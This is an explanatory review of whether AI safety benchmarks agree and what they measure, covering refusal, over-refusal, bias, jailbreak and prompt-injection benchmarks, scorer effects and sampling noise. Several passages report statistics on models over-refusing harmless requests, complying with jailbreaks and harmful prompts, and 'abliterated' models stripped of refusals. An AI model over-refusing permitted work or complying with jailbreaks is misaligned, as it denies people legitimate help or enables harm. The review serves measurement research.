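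Researchers could easily test this by having a language model rescore the answers that the models have already given to AdvBench and Health-ORSC. If AdvBench then grouped with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, the third trait would mostly have been a product of string matching. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues don't report this test, but they do warn that their names for the traits summarise statistical patterns and are not necessarily validated constructs.

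### Is refusing harmful requests even one trait?

In another study, *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) asked whether a single benchmark measures a single trait. They audited HELM Safety, a Stanford suite that combines five benchmarks into one score. They thought that a tendency to refuse harmful requests was a good candidate for a real, measurable trait, and that four of the five datasets might plausibly measure it.

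Three of the four benchmarks were nearly useless for comparing the 81 models in the suite. The average pass rate on Simple Safety Tests, Anthropic Red Team and the harmful part of XSTest was between 92% and 94%, and almost every model passed almost every item. Land and Bikel (2026) had a similar problem when they looked for wrong labels in other benchmarks for *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*. They had to drop 1,685 items because every generative model gave the same answer, and a large share of these were safety questions. Benchmarks on which models differ so little can't confirm or refute a shared trait among current models.

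That left HarmBench, with a pass rate of 67%. Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the results, fitted IRT models to the rest using different numbers of traits, and checked how well each model predicted the hidden results. The best one-trait model gave the true outcome an average probability of about 72% (geometric mean). A model with three traits, one for each of HarmBench's types of request, gave it about 77% and did better on all five random splits of the data.

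The three types are direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The first two traits have a correlation of 0.79, so models that refuse direct requests usually refuse similar requests inside a longer scenario. The copyright trait correlates less with the other two, at 0.45 and 0.60. Stewart and colleagues plausibly suggest that whether a model reproduces a song lyric depends largely on whether it memorised the lyric in training, which has little to do with its willingness to refuse.

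The researchers also compared OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. If HarmBench measured only one trait, models from either company with the same overall refusal ability should be equally likely to pass any given item. But on 13 of the 398 items, the two companies' models differed even when matched on overall ability. When the researchers matched them separately within each type of request, the models still differed on only one item. Models from the two companies can therefore reach similar total scores by passing different items. However, the comparison included only 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models, so it could have missed real differences, and the narrower matching could also have hidden some.

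The audit is evidence against reading a HarmBench score as a measure of one thing, but it is weaker evidence against a few shared traits than its title and conclusion suggest. When Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright items, adding a second trait raised the average probability assigned to the true outcome only from about 75% to 76%. This small improvement is probably real, since it appeared in every split. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues probably left out the copyright items too, since they count 296 HarmBench items where the audit has 398. For the remaining items, treating refusal as one trait is a reasonable approximation.

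Scoring is again a weak point. Two language models graded the HELM answers, and the audit counted an answer as a pass only if both gave it a perfect mark. Stewart and colleagues did not try HarmBench's own classifier, and the traits might look different with it.

### Could the shared trait just be capability?

If safety benchmarks agree with each other, it may simply be because more capable models score higher on all of them. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) made this objection well known. Its title means presenting improvements in general capability as progress on safety.

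They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, a weighted sum of its results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between this score and the models' results on safety benchmarks, scored so that higher always meant safer. For comparison, the average correlation between pairs of capability benchmarks was 0.68.

| Safety benchmark | Correlation with capability |
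|---|---|
| ETHICS (recognising moral considerations) | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench (quality of conversation) | 0.79 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions (bias) | −0.37 |
| HarmBench requests with jailbreaks | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Sycophancy (not just agreeing with the user) | −0.67 |
| WMDP (lacking knowledge useful for weapons) | −0.81 to −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely track capability. ETHICS and TruthfulQA correlate with capability more strongly than capability tests usually correlate with each other. The truthfulness trait may therefore be little more than general knowledge. However, Ren and colleagues used a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, while the IRT study scored written answers.

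The objection is much weaker for refusal. A jailbreak is a trick for getting a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse, and in 2024 the more capable models were, if anything, slightly worse at resisting jailbreaks. If capability has only a weak, negative relation to what HarmBench and SORRY-Bench measure, it can't explain why they rank models so similarly. Such correlations can also depend heavily on which models are sampled. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, the correlation between capability and misalignment shrank from −0.45 to −0.16 when the number of models grew from 21 to 40.

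Refusal strictness may also affect scores on agent tests, not just chat tests. None of the eight benchmarks in the IRT study tests agents, but *Safety, or Just Capability?* reports an association of 0.72 between scores on AgentHarm and safety against jailbreaks. Both measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, so a shared trait would explain the association.

How strictly a model refuses is therefore a decent guide to its rank on another test of harmful requests, but not on a test of prompt injection, since AgentHarm and InjecAgent rank models in nearly unrelated orders.

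## The view that safety benchmarks disagree because they measure different things

Two safety benchmarks can share a label and still reward opposite behaviour. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) classifies two such benchmarks under "bias". One, DecodingTrust-Fair, gives a model a person's attributes, including race and gender, and asks whether that person earns more than $50,000 a year. A model scores best when its predictions are the same for every group. The other tests whether a model treats groups differently when the situation calls for it, on topics that include asylum claims. A model that gave every group identical answers would score perfectly on the first benchmark and badly on the second.

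On this view, two models can swap places between safety benchmarks even if both benchmarks are reliable, because the benchmarks measure different properties. A weightlifter and a marathon runner swap places between a bench press and a long race, although both are tests of "fitness" and both results are accurate. A ranking should carry over to other tests of the same construct, the property a benchmark is meant to measure, but not necessarily to other tests of "safety".

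This explanation doesn't help much with filter-bank CSP's reversals in brain decoding, which occurred between datasets with the same task.

### Traits and methods

Psychologists call the general problem one of construct validity, meaning whether a test measures the property it is meant to measure. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that users care whether a model can do mathematics, not how it does on a particular maths benchmark.

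Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, set out two checks that need only the correlations between tests:

- **Convergent validity:** tests of the same construct should agree, even if they use different methods.
- **Discriminant validity:** tests of different constructs should agree less than tests of the same one.

Any test combines a trait with a method, so two tests can agree because they share either. To separate the two, Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring several traits by several methods and putting all the correlations in one matrix. One of their examples comes from a 1934 study of schoolchildren. This part of it covers two traits, each measured by classmates' ratings and by a word-association test:

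| | Courtesy, ratings | Honesty, ratings | Courtesy, word test | Honesty, word test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtesy, ratings | (0.82) | | | |
| Honesty, ratings | 0.74 | (0.80) | | |
| Courtesy, word test | 0.13 | 0.14 | (0.28) | |
| Honesty, word test | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.27 | (0.38) |

The numbers in brackets are reliabilities, which measure how consistent a test's results are. The two measures of courtesy correlate at only 0.13, so convergent validity is very poor. Ratings of courtesy and honesty correlate at 0.74, which is almost as high as their reliabilities. Popular children may have got good ratings for everything.

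A test can also fail because it correlates too strongly with tests of other traits. Three parts of a 1930s test of "social intelligence" correlated with each other at 0.23 to 0.31. Their correlations with parts of an ordinary mental-ability test that used different methods were slightly higher, at 0.29 to 0.40. Campbell and Fiske concluded that these results totally failed to establish social intelligence as a separate trait.

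### Fifty-six benchmarks, grouped by concept

Desai and colleagues adapted these checks to AI. They ran 53 models on 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks, with up to about 1,000 items from each. They looked up what each benchmark's paper said it measured and grouped similar descriptions under a shared concept. They used four capability concepts (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation) and seven safety concepts (refusal, over-refusal, safety detection, ethics, privacy, unsafe behaviour and bias). Safety detection means recognising unsafe content.

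They then dropped eight benchmarks. On four, the best model was barely ahead of the median one. The other four ranked three models differently from HELM, an established evaluation project, apparently because of how the models had to format their answers. One of these four required one-word replies, but 52 of its 1,000 questions needed two words, and 47 models got all 52 wrong.

On the remaining 48 benchmarks, model rankings agreed fairly consistently within each capability concept. Within refusal, safety detection and bias, the correlations varied widely and were often close to zero or negative. The average correlation within a concept was 0.29 higher for capability than for safety. This gap was 0.21 among models released before October 2024 and 0.38 among newer ones, so old, weak models don't explain it.

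Averages can hide detail, so Desai and colleagues also compared benchmarks item by item, using the 37 that score each answer as right or wrong. For each pair of benchmarks, they hid a fifth of the results and predicted them in two ways. The first method gave each model a single trait for both benchmarks, and the second gave it a separate trait for each. Both methods used the item response formula described earlier, with every item's discrimination set to 1. If both benchmarks measure the same thing, the second trait should barely improve the predictions.

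Desai and colleagues scored the predictions by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), as the MOABB studies did for decoders. The table shows how much AUC rose with separate traits.

| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC |
|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
| One knowledge, one reasoning | 0.011 |
| Same capability concept | 0.012 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
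| Same safety concept | 0.032 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

Allowing for separate traits brings only small gains, but the gains are larger for safety benchmarks that share a label than for capability benchmarks, which supports the view. The gain for refusal is closer to the gains for capability benchmarks than its erratic rank correlations suggest, so other safety concepts must account for much of the difference.

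Capability benchmarks do badly on the other check. Once summarisation was left out, two benchmarks of the same capability agreed no better, on average, than benchmarks of different capabilities. These benchmarks therefore can't be used to distinguish reasoning from knowledge, even if the two are separate abilities. Kearns offers a likely reason, which is that model size predicts performance on so many tasks that a statistical search for shared abilities tends to find size instead. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't remove the effect of general ability. Some of the contrast between capability and safety may therefore come from model size raising all capability scores together, rather than from better test design.

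### How a model can fail a bias test through poor reasoning

BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, shows how a test can measure something other than what its label suggests. Parrish, Chen and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for its more than 58,000 multiple-choice questions about stereotypes. In one, a girl and a boy stay behind after a maths class to talk to the teacher. The question is "Who is bad at math?", and the options are the girl, the boy and some version of "unknown". The text doesn't include enough information to tell, so "unknown" is correct. A longer version adds that one of them found the class too easy and the other was afraid of failing, so the correct answer becomes the one who was afraid of failing.

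A model that answers "the girl" to the short version may be following a stereotype, or it may have failed to detect that the answer isn't in the text and picked one of the two children. Accuracy counts both mistakes equally. On the longer version, a model can lose marks through poor reading comprehension alone.

Parrish and colleagues anticipated this and added a bias score, which depends on the direction of the errors. For the short versions, it is

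bias score = (1 − accuracy) × (2s − 1),

where s is the share of answers other than "unknown" that fit the stereotype. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 short questions correctly. If all 40 of the first model's errors fit the stereotype, its bias score is 0.4 × 1 = 40%. If the second model's errors split evenly, its score is 0. They have the same accuracy, but only the first shows the bias that the questions were written to detect. (To catch a model that always picks the girl, BBQ also asks "Who is good at math?")

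A model can rank first on one of the two measures and last on the other. Among the models that Parrish and colleagues tested, UnifiedQA had the highest overall accuracy, but about 77% of its errors on the short versions fitted the stereotype, the largest share of any model. The least accurate model, RoBERTa-Base, had the smallest share, 56%.

Desai and colleagues checked whether BBQ accuracy behaves like a bias test or a reasoning test. Their relabelling statistic is the benchmark's average correlation with reasoning benchmarks minus its average correlation with other bias benchmarks, ignoring signs. It was 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23), so BBQ accuracy correlates more strongly with reasoning benchmarks. DecodingTrust-Fair correlates more strongly with knowledge benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.14, possibly because models that have learned more about real income inequalities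 predict larger gaps between groups.

The result is good evidence that BBQ accuracy isn't interchangeable with other bias tests, but weaker evidence that it measures reasoning. Bias benchmarks agree so little with each other that almost any of them might correlate better with tests of something else. Some of that disagreement may come from the study itself, because on the benchmark that rewards treating groups differently when appropriate, it instructed models to ignore all protected characteristics. Companies with the best-reasoning models may also put the most effort into reducing bias, which would produce the same correlation even if BBQ were a perfect bias test. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models tended to do worse on BBQ's ambiguous questions, so the correlation may depend on which questions are used and how they are scored.

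A more direct check would use questions with the same structure but no stereotype, such as one about a person in a red coat and a person in a blue coat. A model that wrongly names one of them as often as it does in BBQ probably has a reasoning problem. If a model makes the mistake only when a stereotype is available, bias is the better explanation.

The distinction between accuracy and bias scores on BBQ matters because companies report accuracy. BBQ was the only bias benchmark that Desai and colleagues found in the release documents for OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and one of two for Claude Opus 4.6. A buyer who reads higher BBQ accuracy as lower bias could be choosing the model with better reading comprehension. Parrish and colleagues warn that even a good bias score doesn't prove a model is unbiased, since BBQ covers only certain stereotypes from the English-speaking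 United States.

### Refusal and over-refusal

Test designers sometimes want benchmarks to disagree. A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on a test of refusing harmful requests, but it would be useless. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) therefore built *OR-Bench*, a large test of over-refusal, which they define as refusing when a safe and plausible answer is possible. A typical case is refusing to tell a shopkeeper which shoplifting methods to look out for. They had a language model rewrite harmful prompts into harmless ones that still looked suspicious, then used a panel of three models to remove any that remained harmful.

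Among 32 models, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones (Spearman correlation 0.89). When both tests are scored so that higher is better, the correlation becomes −0.89, and the tests rank the models in nearly opposite orders. Desai and colleagues found a weaker average correlation of −0.42 across several refusal and over-refusal benchmarks. When they applied the relabelling test to OR-Bench, the benchmark fitted its own label much better than any capability they tried, with statistics from −0.62 to −0.52.

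Refusal and over-refusal are therefore different constructs, since one concerns harmful requests and the other harmless ones. But they need not reflect two independent model traits. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one trait, refusal strictness, accounted for much of both. The gain of 0.062 from using separate traits doesn't rule this out, because the single-trait formula can't represent a trait that raises scores on one benchmark and lowers them on the other. Desai and colleagues reversed the scores of some other benchmarks to get around this, but don't mention doing so here.

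Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026), in *SSP-Bench*, provide figures that show both the trade-off and its limits. They tested models on newly generated harmful and harmless prompts:

| Model | Safe responses to harmful prompts | Helpful responses to harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 99.3% | 67.8% |
| GPT-5 | 96.9% | 92.8% |
| Claude 4.5 | 93.2% | 96.8% |
| Phi-4 | 86.7% | 89.2% |
| Grok 4 | 68.6% | 99.6% |
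| Gemini 3 | 55.5% | 100.0% |

Across the 14 models in Deniz and colleagues' main results, the two rankings have a Spearman correlation of about −0.8. They describe this pattern as a single axis from refusing to complying. But GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 each beat Phi-4 on both tests, so a model can do better on one without doing worse on the other.

### Two constructs in one average

Deniz and colleagues also show how much averaging tests that measure different things can mislead. An existing leaderboard, aiXamine, combines nine safety tests into one score. Seven measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, and the other two use a classifier to check whether its output contains harmful language.

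Across 24 models, the ranking by the nine-test average had a Kendall's tau of −0.016 with the ranking on the new harmful prompts, so the two agreed on only about half of model pairs. The average of the seven refusal tests alone had a tau of 0.67, which means it agreed with the new ranking on about five pairs in six. The two language tests were negatively related to the new ranking. Deniz and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a model that refuses a lot gives the classifier little output to score, while a model that produces a lot of text does well on these tests and badly on refusal.

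This is the best evidence for the view so far. The tests of refusal agreed fairly well, and the apparent complete failure to generalize came from two tests that measured something else. It is less clear how common the problem is. Deniz and colleagues say they found the same thing in HELM Safety, which includes XSTest, a test they describe as measuring over-refusal. XSTest did correlate negatively with the new ranking, but HELM's full average agreed with the new ranking slightly better than the refusal-only average did (0.60 against 0.51). With only ten models, that difference amounts to two of the 45 pairs of models, but it doesn't support the idea that mixing constructs spoiled HELM's ranking.

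### Shared format against shared concept

If benchmarks disagree because they measure different concepts, a shared concept should predict agreement better than a shared format. Desai and colleagues tested this on the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, which they sorted into three formats: multiple choice, free answers that must match a reference exactly, and free answers scored by a language model. They used both concept and format to predict how strongly each pair of benchmarks correlated. The coefficient was 0.275 for a shared format and 0.138 for a shared concept. When they reduced the formats to two, scored by a language model or not, a shared concept no longer predicted agreement.

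One refusal benchmark with multiple-choice questions ranked models more like other multiple-choice benchmarks than like the refusal benchmarks with free answers. The pattern was even clearer for bias, where the average correlation was 0.72 higher between race and gender scores on the same benchmark than between scores for the same group on different benchmarks.

This looks much like the schoolchildren's ratings. It weakens the view, because many benchmarks may differ in question format and scoring rather than in what they are meant to measure. But a regression can only partly separate concept from format in these data, since most refusal benchmarks use a judge and no reasoning benchmark does. Campbell and Fiske's full matrix would separate them better, and *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* comes closer to that design by crossing prompts with scorers.

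Method effects can also be worth measuring. Campbell and Fiske noted that the line between trait and method depends on what the tester wants to know. A tendency to agree with every statement distorts the results of most questionnaires, but a psychologist who studies agreeableness may want to measure it. Similarly, a model may pick the safe option in a multiple-choice question but write out harmful instructions when asked. These are different behaviors, and a buyer may want to know about both.

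### Can this view excuse any disagreement?

Desai and colleagues do not treat weak correlations as proof of bad benchmarks. They give the example of the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns by adding up scores for five signs. These signs need not correlate with each other, and a lack of correlation does not mean that one of them is invalid. Safety concepts may be similar, because what counts as safe can depend on the task, the user and the setting.

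One objection to this defence is that it can be used whenever two bias benchmarks disagree, because someone can always say that each measures a different part of bias. If no result could count against a benchmark, a buyer would learn very little from its score.

To make this view testable, designers should say in advance which other tests theirs ought to agree with. Each supposed part of a construct should have at least two tests, preferably with different methods, that rank models alike. This requirement applies even to the Apgar score, since two doctors who check the same baby's pulse should still agree.

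Refusal of plainly harmful requests does fairly well by this standard. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that HarmBench and SORRY-Bench agree closely despite their different scorers. The seven older refusal tests also predicted the ranking on new prompts. The wider group that Desai and colleagues labelled "refusal" does worse, but it also includes jailbreaks, translated prompts and multiple-choice questions. Removing those would probably improve agreement, but if researchers remove them only after seeing the correlations, they need to confirm the improvement on new models.

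The evidence for this view is weak for bias benchmarks. They may well measure different kinds of bias, but nobody has yet sorted them into groups that agree even when their methods differ. Until someone does, it is a reasonable guess that they disagree because they measure different things, but also that some of them don't work.

Evidence from outside the benchmarks could help decide whether this view is right. If two tests measure different kinds of bias, each should predict a different kind of unfair treatment when people use the models. Yu and colleagues recommend linking safety benchmarks to real outcomes in this way, and warn that halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm.

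## How much of the disagreement is chance

Some disagreement between benchmarks would disappear if researchers ran the same comparison on a larger scale. A small set of models gives a poor estimate of how strongly two benchmarks correlate, just as a brain-decoding dataset with ten subjects gives a poor estimate of one pipeline's advantage over another. Adding models improves the estimate of the correlation, but only adding test items, or subjects in brain decoding, can change which of two particular models scores higher.

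### Correlations from a handful of models

*Safety, or Just Capability?* tested up to 22 models from nine companies on agent-safety benchmarks, using the official code. The correlation between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety was +0.02 with 18 models, but it had been −0.64 with the first seven. The earlier result looked like a trade-off in which models that refuse harmful tasks also raise false alarms about harmless behaviour.

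The correlation between R-Judge specificity and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, also fell, from 0.85 on the first nine models to 0.16 on 20 models.

If two rankings of n models are unrelated, their Spearman correlation averages 0 with a standard error of

1/√(n − 1).

The last column of this table shows how large a true correlation must be for a study to have an 80% chance of finding it statistically significant. The audit reports the figure for 18 models, and the others come from the same calculation.

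| Models | Standard error if unrelated | Smallest correlation detectable 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| 12 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| 18 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| 53 | 0.14 | 0.38 |

With seven models, unrelated rankings produce a correlation of 0.64 or stronger, positive or negative, about one time in seven. The researchers also drew random sets of seven from their 18 models. A quarter of these sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, about the share expected from unrelated rankings. Chance is therefore enough to explain the apparent trade-off.

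The drop from 0.85 to 0.16 is harder to explain by chance, because unrelated rankings of nine models would reach 0.85 less than 1% of the time. Selection probably played a part, since a study with several benchmarks and metrics produces dozens of correlations, and the largest ones get attention but are also the most likely to be inflated by luck. The first nine models may also have been an unusual group. At some point the researchers replaced the companies' published MMLU scores with their own measurements, which could also have changed the correlation.

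Even with 18 models, the correlation depends on which companies are included. It was +0.02 across all the models, but ranged from −0.22 to +0.39 when the researchers left out one company at a time. The safest conclusion is that there is no good evidence of a trade-off, though the two scores may still be related.

### How uncertain is each score?

Suppose a model gives safe answers to 40 of 50 prompts. Its score is 80%, but the 95% interval runs from about 67% to 89%. Another model with a true rate of 75% could easily score higher on another 50 prompts. With 160 safe answers out of 200, the interval narrows to about 74% to 85%, so halving its width takes about four times as many prompts.

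Models that are rarely harmful are the hardest to compare. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers one model that gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts and another that does so for 0.5%. HarmBench, with 400 prompts, would detect the difference 19% of the time, and AdvBench, with 520, would detect it 23% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would require about 3,700 prompts per model. These harm rates are assumptions, and the calculation treats the two models' results as independent samples. Fewer prompts may be needed if both models are given the same ones. If the harm rates were 8% and 4%, half of the eight suites Kaur examined would be large enough.

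A suite that is too small to rank two safe models can still put a useful upper limit on the harm rate of one of them. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, its harm rate on such prompts is below 0.57% with 95% confidence.

Both calculations assume that the prompts are independent, but benchmark designers often write many versions of the same request. If each request has m versions and the answers to them have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of prompts is the actual number divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 25 versions of each request and a correlation of only 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts would count as about 150 independent ones.

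A model may also answer the same prompt differently on another run. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), models changed whether they refused on 7.8% of prompts at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness, and on 19.4% at temperature 1. Testing each prompt once misclassified 7.6% of them. Some of these errors cancel out in a model's total, but the rest can change the order of models whose totals are close. The paper recommends at least three answers per prompt.

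Models at either end of a ranking are less likely to change places than those in the middle. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Gemma-2-IT stayed among the three safest of the 13 models under every evaluation condition compared.

### How many reversals would more test items remove?

A shortage of test items can't explain why the benchmarks in the agent-safety audit disagree overall. The researchers repeatedly split each benchmark's items into random halves and compared the rankings from the two halves. After a correction for the halves' shorter length, the correlation was 0.99 for R-Judge specificity, 0.98 for InjecAgent and 0.96 for AgentHarm. AgentHarm has only 44 tasks, but its safety scores run from 0.24 to 0.89, so most models are far enough apart to rank reliably.

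Noise in the scores pulls a correlation toward zero, approximately according to

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2).

At reliabilities of 0.99 and 0.96, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.49. Adding more items would therefore hardly change the correlation of +0.02 between R-Judge and AgentHarm.

Individual reversals are less certain. In 90 of the 153 possible pairs of the 18 models, one model is safer on AgentHarm and the other is safer on InjecAgent, according to the published scores. In about 33 of these 90 pairs, the difference is larger than its 95% margin of error on both benchmarks. This count is conservative because it treats the two models' results as separate samples and assumes that AgentHarm scores vary as much as possible from task to task. Testing on more items would probably eliminate some of the other 57 or so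 reversals, confirm others, and reveal a few that don't appear in the current scores.

InjecAgent scores are also uncertain because they leave out answers that the software can't interpret, and adding more items wouldn't reduce this uncertainty. Only 39% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers were valid. Its score is 0.32, but it would be 0.12 if all the invalid answers counted as safe and 0.74 if they all counted as successful attacks. Counting invalid answers as safe for every model moves Llama 3.1 8B from second least safe of the 18 models to sixth least safe.

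Some reversals remain even then. On AgentHarm, Llama 3.1 70B scores 0.78 and GPT-4o-mini scores 0.31, but on InjecAgent Llama scores 0.35 and GPT-4o-mini scores 0.88. GPT-4o-mini still leads on InjecAgent, by 0.74 to 0.55, if every invalid answer is counted in Llama's favour and against GPT-4o-mini. Both leads are about five times their standard error. Chance is a very poor explanation for a reversal that large, even allowing for its selection from 153 pairs.

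### When averaging benchmarks helps

Averaging several benchmarks can produce a more stable ranking, as long as they have something in common. If k benchmarks correlate with each other at r, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of their average:

reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

The researchers used this correction for the split halves, with k = 2. It works because the shared part of the scores adds up across benchmarks, while the unrelated parts partly cancel. Reliability here means the expected correlation between the average score on k benchmarks and the average on another k of the same kind.

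The audit reports a median correlation of 0.22 between its measures. At that correlation, combining four benchmarks would give a reliability of 0.53, combining ten would give 0.74, and reaching 0.9 would take 32. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, and two tests that correlate that closely have a combined reliability of 0.94.

But 0.22 is too high for agent safety, because the measures behind it include MMLU and another knowledge test. The correlations among the three safety scores are 0.30 (R-Judge and InjecAgent), 0.02 (R-Judge and AgentHarm), and −0.33 (InjecAgent and AgentHarm), which average almost exactly zero. If the benchmarks have no trait in common, averaging more of this kind wouldn't make the ranking more reliable. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, estimated the reliability of a different four-benchmark safety composite at 0.251, but the 95% interval, from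 0 to 0.879, is too wide to tell whether that composite is useless or very good.

*AI Cartography* (2026) expresses the same idea in terms of variances. The reliability of an average is the variance due to stable differences between models, divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. Part of the error variance comes from particular models doing well on particular benchmarks. This part is inversely proportional to the number of benchmarks, and adding questions to the existing benchmarks doesn't reduce it.

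In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) analysed the results of 15 models on 100 MMLU questions from each of 57 subjects. Each question was worded in 100 ways, giving 570,000 answers per model. Every model had a clear rank when they treated each answer as a separate observation, but the ranks overlapped when they treated the subjects as a sample of all possible subjects. Three different models could then plausibly have been fourth.

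Users often want to know how a model will rank on a task that nobody has tested yet, and adding more tasks helps even less with this. In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026), Neuhof and Benjamini construct a range that should contain a model's rank on a new task. In their simulations, the range was about as wide with 60 tasks as with 20. Testing on more tasks shows how much a model's rank varies but doesn't reduce that variation. The method also assumes that the new task resembles the old ones, which is doubtful if a new safety benchmark covers a different risk.

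### Broad suites have less stable rankings

Zhang and Hardt (2024) describe a related problem for designers of broad suites in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*. They measured a suite's diversity by how much the ranking of models differs between its tasks. To measure stability, they made changes that should not matter and looked for the largest resulting change in the overall ranking.

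For seven suites that average scores, the change replaced some correct answers with random ones. This brings the models' scores on a task closer together without changing their expected order, so the task counts for less in the average. Diversity and instability had a correlation of 0.96. The worst change reversed the order of 11% of model pairs on GLUE, a suite of similar language tasks, and 54% on the much more varied Open LLM Leaderboard.

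Rankings on the leaderboard's six tasks agreed barely more than chance would produce. The reported diversity corresponds to a Kendall's W of 0.18, and six unrelated rankings would average 0.17. But Zhang and Hardt included only the top 100 of the leaderboard's thousands of models, and models with similar overall scores are easy to reorder. The 54% is also a worst case, found by a search that could randomise almost all the answers to a task. When the search had to leave at least half of each task's answers intact, the worst change it found reversed 13% of pairs.

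Other suites rank models by how often they beat each other. Adding a model to one of these suites can change the ranking even if the existing scores stay the same. Zhang and Hardt give an example with three models and nine tasks, in which models 1 and 2 tie with ten wins each. A fourth model is added that loses to model 2 on all nine tasks but to model 1 on only six, which puts model 2 ahead by 19 wins to 16. Across the 11 suites of this type, the correlation between diversity and instability was weaker, at 0.61.

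Some sets of results avoid such inconsistencies. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) draws on a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen that gives conditions under which deciding each pair of models by majority always produces a consistent ranking. A safety suite that mixes refusal, over-refusal and prompt injection may not meet these conditions. Its designers could make the ranking more stable by dropping the tests whose rankings differ from the rest, but the suite would then cover fewer risks. They could avoid this trade-off by reporting the scores separately.

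### Disagreement across dozens of models

Desai and colleagues found many correlations near or below zero between benchmarks with the same safety label, and the small sample of models can't explain them. The 53 models come from only 31 families, but even if each family counts as a single model, a true correlation of 0.7 would produce an estimate between about 0.46 and 0.85 in 95% of studies.

Real agreement can be detected in much smaller studies if it is strong. The correlation between AgentHarm and resistance to jailbreaks, adjusted for knowledge, is 0.72 across only 19 models. Resampling whole companies gives a wide interval, from 0.17 to 0.97, but it excludes zero.

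A failure to find agreement is much weaker evidence. The W of 0.10 for four agent benchmarks comes from only 11 models. If two benchmarks had a true correlation of 0.5, a test on 11 models would be significant only about a third of the time, and about one time in seven after correcting for testing six pairs. W is more informative because it combines all six pairs. A true average correlation of 0.5 would produce a significant W about nine times in ten, but an average of 0.2 would do so only about four times in ten. If the study's scores are right, strong overall agreement is unlikely, but modest agreement is quite possible.

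The audit similarly found no significant relation between any of its safety scores and success on ordinary customer-service tasks after adjusting for knowledge. But the interval for AgentHarm ran from −0.79 to +0.23, so safer models could be considerably worse at these tasks without the study detecting it.

Larger samples also can't correct a scoring rule that rewards the wrong behaviour. R-Judge's official score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. A program that labelled every record "unsafe" would score 0.69, ahead of five of the 21 models with valid results, and would score about the same on a million records if the proportion of unsafe ones didn't change.

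## How much comes from scoring and question format

Each safety benchmark has its own prompts, question format and scorer. When two benchmarks rank models differently, any of these could be the reason, and we can't tell which from the published scores. One way to find out is to score the responses to every benchmark's prompts with every benchmark's scorer, as Khan and Hadfield-Menell did for five benchmarks in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*.

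### Five prompt sets and five scorers

All five benchmarks base their categories of harm on the usage policies of major AI providers, but their scorers use very different thresholds for what counts as harmful.

| Benchmark | What the scorer looks for | Judge | Average with its own prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmEval | any ethical concern | GPT-4o-mini | 0.57 |
| HEx-PHI | degree of policy violation, from 1 to 5 | GPT-4o-mini | 2.5 out of 5 |
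| JailbreakBench | specific harmful details | Llama 3 70B | 0.20 |
| StrongREJECT | a specific, convincing answer without a refusal | GPT-4o-mini | 0.21 |
| ForbiddenQuestions | some level of answer | ChatGLM2-6B | 0.97 |

The 13 open models were four ordinary chat models, six popular fine-tuned versions (some for finance or medicine), and three "abliterated" models, which had been modified to remove their tendency to refuse. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers judged the same answers, so differences between scorers can't come from variation in the models' answers.

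The difference in scorers accounts for the whole gap in the table's last column between the unsafe rates for the JailbreakBench prompts (0.20) and the ForbiddenQuestions prompts (0.97). When the JailbreakBench scorer was used on the answers to both sets, the unsafe rate was 0.20 for its own prompts and only about 0.12 for the ForbiddenQuestions prompts. Khan and Hadfield-Menell left out the ForbiddenQuestions scorer when they ranked the models because it labelled almost every answer unsafe.

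They also measured how much a model's unsafe rate varied when they changed only the scorer or only the prompts. The median standard deviation was 0.155 when the scorer changed and 0.099 when the prompts changed. Changing the scorer made more difference for eight of the 13 models (one-sided p = 0.05), a result they call suggestive. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer almost certainly doesn't explain this result, because including such an extreme scorer would have raised the median for scorer changes to about 0.3.

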